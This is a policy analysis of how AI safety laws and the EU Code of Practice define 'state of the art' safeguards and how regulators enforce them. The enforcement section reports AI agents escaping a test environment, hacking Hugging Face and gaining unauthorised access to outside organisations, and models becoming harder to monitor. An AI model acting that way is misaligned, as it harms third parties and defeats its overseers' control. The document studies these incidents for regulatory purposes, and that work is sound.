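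A register would help by giving each change a date, but some uncertainty would remain. The state of the art may advance before the AI Office updates the register, so a company could follow it exactly and still be behind. The AI Office could promise not to take action for, say, six months against anyone who uses a registered method. Companies would then have more certainty about enforcement, but the public would wait up to six months longer for better protection. That delay seems reasonable for most safeguards, but not when somebody has just published an attack that defeats the registered method.

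### Who decides at present

For now, each provider first judges whether its own methods are state of the art, and the AI Office reviews that judgement. Neither follows an agreed procedure for identifying the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* help companies work out whether the Act's obligations apply to them, not what counts as state of the art.

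The Scientific Panel is the obvious source of independent advice. The European Commission's (2025) call for members required candidates to be independent of every AI provider when they applied and throughout their term. This excludes the people who know most about the companies' unpublished safeguards, who also have the clearest interest in the result. Under the implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the panel's chair and secretariat appoint a rapporteur for each task, taking account of expertise and possible conflicts of interest, so a dispute over biological filters could go to someone who understands them. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre jointly run the secretariat, so the panel is not wholly separate from the office it advises. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

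Companies that signed the Code also meet the AI Office in a taskforce of signatories. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can supplement their pre-release tests by studying how a model is used after release, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies might use to justify advancing a model's capabilities because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

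The exchange about marginal risk shows how the taskforce can influence a standard without formally setting one. A company that hears the AI Office's view in July can rewrite its framework before anyone asks to see it. The Future Society treats the taskforce as a way to tell providers what the state of the art is, and recommends the register partly because it would inform everyone else. University researchers who develop safeguards have no seat because they are not signatories, although the companies may need to hear about their work.

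Outside the taskforce, the European Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from 28 October that interprets the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The study examines the rules' wording, legal context and purpose, compares the rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist.

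Measure 8.1 does not use the phrase "state of the art", but a provider must describe the four responsibilities in its safety framework, and the framework must be state of the art. The study also draws on other industries, which adds a benchmark that AI companies do not control. If banks or airlines separate the people who take risks from those who check them, an AI company can't defend a weaker arrangement just by showing that its competitors have the same one. A study has less force than a decision against a named provider, but a company that ignored the checklist would probably have to explain why.

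European standards bodies could eventually have more influence than any of these groups, because their harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance. But a standard would not necessarily settle what the state of the art is. In a draft request to the standards bodies, the Commission wrote that the term does not necessarily imply the latest research if it is still experimental or technologically immature. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises this definition as vague to the point of being circular, since it leaves unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. The Code came after the draft request, and its reference to the forefront of research suggests a stricter definition. If a future standard used the older definition, a company could meet it with methods that are out of date under the Code.

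### The first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
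| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company also risks a fine if it refuses access to a model or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. For a disputed filter, this may be more useful than the threat of a fine, because the company could promise to install the new filter by a certain date and nobody would have to rule on whether the old one was no longer state of the art.

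To use Article 92, the AI Office needs people who can test the most advanced models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A statement on the safety chapter in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* had urged a dramatic increase in the AI Office's funding and staff. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Even so, a unit of that size would struggle to repeat every provider's important evaluations, let alone maintain a register of the best methods.

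The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Some accounts give 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August, from an interview with Virkkunen, that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

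More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She added that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

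The answers should help the AI Office with a problem that the Code's definitions create. Identifying what the leading providers accept as best practice requires knowing what they do, and much of that is confidential. The AI Office can put similar questions to several companies and compare their arrangements, for the first time with legal force behind its requests. But it will learn mostly what companies already do, so the answers will be better evidence of best practice than of anything beyond it.

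By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on a Euronews report, reported that the two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

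Uuk reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any decision stating which evaluation method or safeguard is state of the art, and there is no public ruling that a provider has fallen below that level. A spokesman warned in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen. But a recall would more likely depend on whether the risk was acceptable than on whether a better method existed.

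### Definitions supplied by the companies

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that more access to the companies will not be enough, because the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over. Providers still decide much of what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose that these are decisions, so they can present a value judgement as a technical method.

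One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its dangerous capabilities hard to test. In certain tests, OpenAI counted a refusal as completing the task, assuming the model could have done it. This is the cautious choice because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But no experiment can establish which error is worse, so peer review and replication would not have settled the choice.

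OpenAI also found the same model's reasoning harder to monitor reliably than before. It released the model anyway, treated the model's underlying alignment (roughly, its trained tendency to act as intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of oversight. The criticism is more serious here because OpenAI itself decided how much loss was acceptable, and a regulator that checks only whether the company followed its own criteria would find nothing wrong.

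Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office draw up a public taxonomy of the points in a model's development where companies make such judgements. Each provider would have to record what it decided at each point and why, which would let the AI Office compare companies and ask the unusual ones to explain their decisions. Martino Lena thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for a technology that changes this fast. The taxonomy would therefore help the AI Office spot a company that stops testing much earlier than its rivals, but it would not establish how much testing is enough.

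Others would focus on checking what providers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found. This would expose a company that reported a false catch rate for its filter, but not one that chose easy attacks and reported the rate correctly, unless the AI Office also had its own view of which attacks a state-of-the-art test must include.

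## How do other AI laws refer to industry practice?

A provider that signs the Code must test its models with methods that are at least state of the art. Few other AI laws word the duty this strongly, and the wording largely determines whether a company has to act when practice improves. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, companies must take the state of the art into account. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to describe how they incorporate best practice, and Texas gives a defence to some companies that follow a recognised framework. Six American companies have also promised the White House that they will set their own minimum standards.

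| Law or pledge | Verb | Benchmark group | Who judges | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Describe | Standards bodies and the industry | Attorney General and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Describe in detail | Standards bodies and the industry | Attorney General and courts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Describe, and hire an auditor | Standards bodies and the industry | Auditor, then Attorney General and courts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
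| AI Act, Article 8 | Take into account | The AI field generally | The provider or an outside assessor, then national authorities | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Take into account | The AI field generally | The provider, then public authorities | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Texas AI act | Follow, to gain a defence | NIST or a similar body | Attorney General and courts | Loss of the defence |
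| White House Accord | Set internal standards | Each company | Its board and its auditor | No legal penalty |

### California's duty to describe

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Others include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations and its protection of unreleased model weights.

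So the company has to comply with its own framework, but not with best practice. A framework might state that a safety team reviews published standards every year and adopts those it considers suitable. That would probably satisfy the clause if the team actually does the review, but leaving the subject out of the framework would not.

The term "industry-consensus" also suggests a fairly low standard. SB 53 does not define it, but in ordinary English consensus means that most of the industry agrees, so the phrase is close to the "generally recognised rules of technology" in German law. If four of the five leading developers adopt a better filter and the fifth refuses, the fifth can argue that there is no consensus yet. It would be harder for that developer to dismiss a published international standard, although engineers from the same companies often help write those.

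In the earlier example, a company's filter stops 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a university publishes one that stops 990. In California, the company's duty depends on what it wrote in its framework. If it promised to adopt any filter that independent testers find more effective, it must switch or amend the promise. If it promised a filter that stops at least 850, it can keep the old one. If it promised only "suitable filters", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. A company that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguest promise.

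SB 53 contains some checks on this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so competitors and journalists can see when it lowers a threshold. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertises "industry-leading safeguards" while knowing that its rivals' are much better is therefore taking a legal risk. Both checks deal with honesty, so a company with an ordinary filter can meet them by describing it honestly.

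The legislature did treat best practice as a level to reach in one place, where it wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make their disclosures about new models consistent with or superior to industry best practices.

SB 53 is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms and to consider industry best practices in meeting their duties. Better practice elsewhere could then have become evidence that a company's safeguards were too weak. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) still include the view that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But findings do not impose a duty, and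 the framework section contains no duty of care.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would also have let the Attorney General make rules on its definitions. In the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department of Technology only recommends changes for the legislature to make. Courts will therefore probably have to decide what "industry-consensus best practices" means, but the Attorney General has little to sue over if a developer's framework is vague.

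### New York's more detailed version

The version of New York's law that passed in 2025 would have required developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that version and replaced it with a disclosure law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the change in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

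The two laws differ slightly. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each matter, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. The single sentence about an annual review would be risky in New York, because it gives no detail and names no standard that the company follows. But a company could still comply there by describing a weak practice in detail.

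In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, may also adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, require each developer to list the main published standards, state which ones it follows and explain why it rejects the others. A developer could still reject them all, but it would have to give its reasons openly.

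Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office probably could not require a particular device without a new statute, because the examples in its rulemaking section all concern information, such as what companies report after an incident and whether they send in their frameworks.

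New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit can seek penalties when a company fails to publish a compliant document, misleads the public, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

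The New York legislature found that major developers had already voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. Lawmakers then required every large developer to publish a framework. Unlike a moving standard, the act adopted industry practice only once, and only for publication. It left the quality of the safeguards to each company.

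### What would an auditor in Illinois check?

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It repeats California's framework clause almost word for word but adds a yearly independent audit. The law firm Cooley sees this as a move from transparency to verification, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later.

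The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

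The audit covers compliance with the act's framework section, so the auditor checks the company against the statute's list of topics and the company's own framework. If the company wrote that it attacks its filter every quarter and will not release a model when more than 15% of attacks succeed, the auditor can look for four sets of results and compare them with the 15% limit. The auditor has no basis for reporting a violation merely because a rival's filter lets through 1%. A company with mediocre safeguards should get a clean report if its framework describes them accurately, while a company that promised that no more than 5% of attacks would succeed and measured 6% may have to explain a material deviation.

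The auditor has some room to go beyond the framework. Its report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real responsibility and power. If it finds deviations, it must explain them and may recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes. If a framework promises an annual review of industry practice, the auditor can ask who carried it out, which practices they compared and why they rejected the better filter. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so having no answer could embarrass it publicly.

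The General Assembly used a much stronger verb for the audit itself, saying that the auditor "shall" work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Illinois therefore demands more of audit methods than of the developer's safeguards, much as the Code does. Accountants developed generally accepted auditing standards for financial statements, so the first auditors will have to work out what those standards mean for a company's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen.

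Over time, the same few audit firms may serve several developers. They would owe each client confidentiality, but an auditor who has seen several good ways to run a review is likely to ask more of the next client. This could give Illinois an informal benchmark that its statute does not contain.

A poor audit report is not a violation in itself, though it would give the Attorney General useful evidence. The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum of 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

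### "Generally acknowledged" in the AI Act

Articles 8 and 50(2) of the AI Act require companies to meet a standard, so accurately describing their practices is not enough. But that standard is lower than the Code's. Article 8 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. These systems must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

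The phrase "generally acknowledged" in Article 8 restores the test of acceptance that the Code's definition omits. Suppose researchers publish a method that halves the errors a hiring system makes about older applicants, and a second team confirms it. That might be enough to move the forefront of research under the Code's definition. But under Article 8, the system's provider could reply that the field has not yet generally acknowledged the method. The German text uses *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines "generally recognised", from the lowest level in the Kalkar decision, with "state of the art", from the middle level. A German court would have to decide which part of the phrase matters more.

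The Act's wording supports treating the two levels as different. Article 55, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, refers to the state of the art without the words "generally acknowledged", and courts usually assume that a change of wording within a statute is meant to change the meaning. The looser definition in the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies also suits Article 8 better than it suits the Code.

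The verb weakens the requirement further, because a provider that must take something into account can weigh it against other things. The phrase still limits the provider of the hiring system, which would find it hard to defend a method that the field abandoned years ago, since a method can lose general acknowledgement. It also gives the provider some protection, because an authority should not expect a level of accuracy that no acknowledged method can reach.

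In practice, much of the content of Article 8 will come from harmonised standards, which have been slow to arrive. The article was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission cited the missing standards and proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

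Article 50(2) requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which technical standards may reflect. The article can therefore require much more of an image generator than of a chatbot, because an image can carry an invisible watermark that survives cropping, while a short text has little room to hide one.

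Cost is the main difference from the Code's definition of the state of the art, which does not mention it. A company with a cheap watermark could reject a more robust one because it would double the cost of each image, even if every expert acknowledged that it was better. The authority would then have to judge whether the extra robustness was worth the money.

A voluntary code on marking followed in June 2026. An early draft from December 2025 called for combining several techniques, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the ground that no single technique was sufficient. Such a code may change the standard as well as explain it. Once the main image companies have signed up to a combination of techniques, a company that uses only metadata will have trouble arguing that the field does not acknowledge the combination.

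### Following NIST as a defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, refers to outside practice only in a defence. The act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. This can be the latest version of the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence but also required the company to cure the violation.

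No company in Texas has to follow NIST's guidance, so falling behind it is not a violation. The guidance matters only when the Attorney General brings a case, and then the company has to show that it followed the framework. This gives companies a reason to keep records, but little reason to adopt the best available safeguard. NIST's framework mainly describes a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks, and doesn't set a catch rate for filters. The company with the 900-in-1,000 filter could follow the process carefully and decide to keep the filter.

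Because the Texas act refers to the latest version, NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. Those changes won't necessarily increase safety. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework. A company that relies on the latest version has to keep up with every addition, but it also benefits from every deletion. NIST has no products to sell, so its benchmark avoids the conflict of interest in an industry consensus, but the agency answers to politicians.

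### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, and summarizes the terms as including an instruction to "police yourselves".

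In December the companies agreed on a timetable, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

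The word "internal" makes this the weakest benchmark. The published commitments do not tie the minimum to industry practice, a technical standard or the state of the art, so six companies could set six different minimums and all comply. An auditor could check whether a company meets its own standards, as in Illinois, but there would be no attorney general to act on the findings.

Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents and for independent audits must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The accord would not qualify in its present form because the December commitments do not mention incident reports.

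The accord could still gain legal force through the state laws. If all six companies have an external auditor and a board committee by February, the California Attorney General could argue that these arrangements are now industry-consensus best practice, which every large developer's framework has to address. If a company copies its new internal standards into the framework it publishes in California, it must comply with them there, and it could be penalized for breaking a promise that was only morally binding when made to the White House.

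## Why would a benchmark set by leading firms rise or stall?

Industry practice in areas such as audits and filters can improve quickly or stand still for years. Which happens depends on how a law turns several companies' practices into one requirement, and on what a company gains or loses by exceeding that requirement. A small model with invented figures illustrates the effect of the legal rule before incentives are added.

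### Three developers, four rules

Three firms test their filters on the same fixed set of attacks. Firm A blocks 90% of them, firm B 95% and firm C 99%. A regulator sets next year's requirement by one of four rules: the highest level (99%), the mean (94.7%), the median (95%) or the level that all three reach (90%). Any firm below the requirement improves just enough to meet it. The regulator then applies the same rule to the new levels.

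Firms above the requirement may hold their level, or they may relax to the requirement because a weaker filter costs less to run and refuses fewer legitimate users. The table tracks the requirement under each assumption.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2, firms hold | Year 3, firms hold | Year 6, firms hold | Every year, firms relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Mean | 94.7 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 94.7 |
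| Median | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Level all reach | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The requirement differs between the two cases only under the mean rule. If B and C keep their current levels, A rises from 90% to the required 94.7%, which raises the mean to 96.2%. A and B must then both rise to 96.2%, which raises the mean to 97.1%. After that, the gap between the requirement and C's 99% shrinks by a third each year. If B and C instead drop to the requirement, all three firms are at 94.7% after one year, and the requirement stays there.

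If attackers make the same number of attempts on each firm, the mean rule gives the public as a whole no added protection when firms relax. About 53 attempts in 1,000 get through on average both before and after the rule, because A's improvement exactly offsets the decline at B and C. When firms relax under the rule based on the level all reach, 100 attempts in 1,000 get through, which is worse than having no rule. That rule's requirement stays at 90% whether the firms hold or relax, so a regulator that watched only the requirement would miss the decline in protection.

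Under the median rule, C's improvements don't affect the requirement, which would stay at 95% even if C reached 99.9%. Under the highest-level rule, any improvement by C raises the requirement at once, but the requirement stays at 99% until a firm does better, and A may not be able to afford to meet it.

A lawmaker might add a ratchet, which lets the requirement rise but never fall. This would not change any figure in the table, where the requirement never falls, but it would matter if a fourth developer arrived with a filter that blocks 70%. On the original figures, the mean would then drop to 88.5%, and the level that all developers reach would drop to 70%.

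Real clauses seldom contain a formula, but they tend to resemble one rule or another. The "generally recognised rules of technology" in German law work roughly like the median, because they depend on what most practitioners accept. The Code's "state of the art" is closer to the highest level, though universities can raise it as well as firms. The model also leaves out attackers, who keep learning, so a firm that doesn't change its filter may block 99% of this year's attacks but only 60% of next year's.

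### Yardstick competition

The model assumes that C holds or relaxes, but economists have studied the choice itself, mostly in industries where a regulator compares firms that do not compete for customers. A local water company has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator will promptly cut its price to match. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. If the others spend £100 per household, the company may charge £100, whatever it spends. It keeps £10 if it spends £90 and loses £10 if it spends £110. In Shleifer's model, each firm then chooses the socially efficient level of cost reduction.

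Yardstick competition needs firms that do not coordinate and that are either alike or different in ways the regulator can observe and correct for. Its results also depend a good deal on how the regulator calculates the yardstick. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) showed this by comparing four versions.

The more a firm's own performance counts toward its target, the less it gains by improving. Managers in the model like some slack, because cutting costs takes effort. With the numbers used in an experiment, a manager who ignored the regulator would choose a cost of 12. If the yardstick is an average in which the firm's own cost has weight *w*, the manager chooses a cost of 12 × *w*. A firm that makes up two thirds of the average therefore chooses 8, and one that makes up a third chooses 4. A firm whose own cost does not count would cut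 everything it could.

Under the best-practice yardstick, the firm with the lowest cost sets the price for all. Firms that lag have a strong incentive to catch up, but the leader gains nothing by cutting its cost further, because its price falls by the same amount. Any common cost between 0 and 12 can persist, and Dijkstra and colleagues expected the firms to settle on 12, which suits them best.

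A 2013 experiment tested this with 132 students in Groningen, who played as firms in pairs for at least 20 rounds. One firm in each pair was twice the size of the other, and the players could chat anonymously before choosing their costs.

| What sets a firm's price | Average price | Rounds in which both firms chose 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest cost in the pair | 11.65 | 92.0% |
| The simple average | 10.99 | 71.2% |
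| The average weighted by size | 10.76 | 43.4% |
| The other firm's cost | 9.80 | 56.1% |

The best-practice yardstick gave consumers the worst prices. However, collusion may not explain all of the 92%, because two firms that never spoke could also end up at 12 under that rule. Dijkstra and colleagues say this makes their results for the rule hard to interpret.

AI safety clauses adopt only half of Shleifer's scheme, because they require lagging firms to catch up but don't reward firms that exceed the benchmark. A water company that beats the benchmark keeps the money, but a developer that blocks 99% of attacks when the law requires 95% gets nothing from the regulator. We can therefore be fairly confident from yardstick competition that A will catch up, but can predict hardly anything about C. C will go further only if customers, insurers or its own fear of an incident make it worth the cost,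 which is less likely for more expensive safeguards.

A regulator could judge each firm only against the others, so that C's improvements would not directly raise its own requirement. On the figures above, A would have to reach 97%, the mean of B and C, while C would have to reach only 92.5%, the mean of A and B. C's improvements would still raise its requirement indirectly, because A's climb to 97% would lift it to 96% the following year.

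A regulator can study five developers closely, but five developers can also collude more easily than fifty. Chong and Huet (2006) modelled two identical firms that repeatedly face a yardstick, and found collusion harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. Having few firms also makes comparison harder. A developer that serves schools faces different attacks from one that serves biology laboratories, so the same catch rate may mean different things.

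### Why a capable firm might hide what it can do

Ratchets are easy to confuse with the *ratchet effect*, which economists first studied in planned economies. A factory that beats its target gets a bigger reward this year but a higher target next year, so its manager holds back. *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1979) described using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

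Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, worked out when holding back pays. A planner deals with one firm over two periods. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, while the planner knows only the odds. The planner also cannot promise to ignore what it learns. If a highly productive firm shows its ability in the first period, it earns a bigger bonus, but the planner then sets terms for the second period that leave it no surplus. The firm will certainly hide its ability if

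Δ ≤ δπ

where Δ is the profit it gives up now by producing less, π is the profit it can expect next period if the planner has learned nothing, and δ is the weight it puts on the future. If Δ is somewhat larger, the firm hides some of the time, and if it is larger still, the firm reveals what it can do.

Now suppose firm C has developed a filter that blocks 99.9% of attacks. Installing it would be worth €10 million to C in avoided incidents and better reputation. But C expects the regulator to demand 99.9% from then on, and it estimates that maintaining that level on larger models would cost an extra €4 million a year for five years. Without discounting future costs, C would spend €20 million to gain €10 million, so it hides the filter to stay free to use something cheaper later. If the extra cost were only €1 million a year, C would install the filter.

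The size of the effect depends on how much C moves the benchmark. If C goes from 99% to 99.9%, the requirement rises by 0.9 points under the highest-level rule, by 0.3 under the mean rule with three firms, by 0.06 under the mean rule with fifteen, and not at all under the median rule. The highest-level rule, which is the most demanding on paper, therefore gives the best firm the strongest reason to hide its progress.

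A firm can hide what it is able to do only while the regulator cannot see it, and a rival's results may reveal it. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, studied two firms whose costs tend to move together. In their scheme, a firm that claims high costs pays a penalty if its rival reports low costs and gets a bonus if the rival also reports high ones. A firm that really has high costs breaks even on average, while a low-cost firm that claims high costs expects to lose money. They showed that this scheme can remove the ratchet effect completely, even if the regulator cannot make promises about the future.

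This is encouraging for the AI Office when it compares developers' answers. If A says that no affordable filter blocks more than 90% while C reports 99%, A would have to explain the difference. But the scheme needs penalties large enough to deter, and under year-by-year contracts it can fail if the law caps those penalties. It also does not protect investment. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche cite earlier work in which firms have no reason to create gains if the regulator is good enough at extracting all of them. Two firms can also defeat the comparison by agreeing on what to report.

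The AI Office could also help by promising that a developer's new method will not become part of that developer's own requirement for two years. Freixas and colleagues note that a planner always does better if it can bind itself, but that a successor may not feel bound and new information may make the promise harmful to keep. The Code makes such a promise even harder to keep, because a better method can move the state of the art regardless of what the AI Office has promised.

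Evidence from outside planned economies is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition, and adding competition nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses yearly surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance but rejected the hypothesis that this weakened managers' incentives. Neither study concerns safety, but they suggest that a rising target alone is not enough to make people hold back, and that it matters whether somebody else can gain by not holding back.

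### Why a firm might want a stricter rule

A firm may even push for a stricter standard if the standard hurts its competitors more than itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises costs across the market, including its own, if the measure raises the price it can charge by more than its average cost. Suppose a mandatory filter costs the dominant firm €1 per unit of service and the small firms €4, and the market price rises by €2. The dominant firm then earns €1 more on each unit, while the small firms earn €2 less. The paper mentions a mandatory product standard as a measure that may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

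The strategy fails, however, if customers would rather do without the service than pay more, because the price then hardly rises. Coate and Kleit examined two well-known cases and found that the facts did not meet the theory's requirements. They accept the theory as valid but consider its practical uses extremely limited.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models this incentive together with the ratchet effect. A regulator announces a standard for cleaner production, firms invest in ways to meet it cheaply, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the firms then compete for customers. An invention can hurt its owner because the regulator will demand more, but it can also help because the stricter standard applies to rivals that lack the invention.

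In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist that expects the regulator to revise the standard invests nothing. Society gets 83% of the possible benefit, compared with 98% if the regulator commits to its original standard. With two competing firms, the figures are 99% and 100%, so the regulator's freedom to revise does almost no harm. Neither firm withholds an invention, because the other might innovate and leave it facing a stricter rule.

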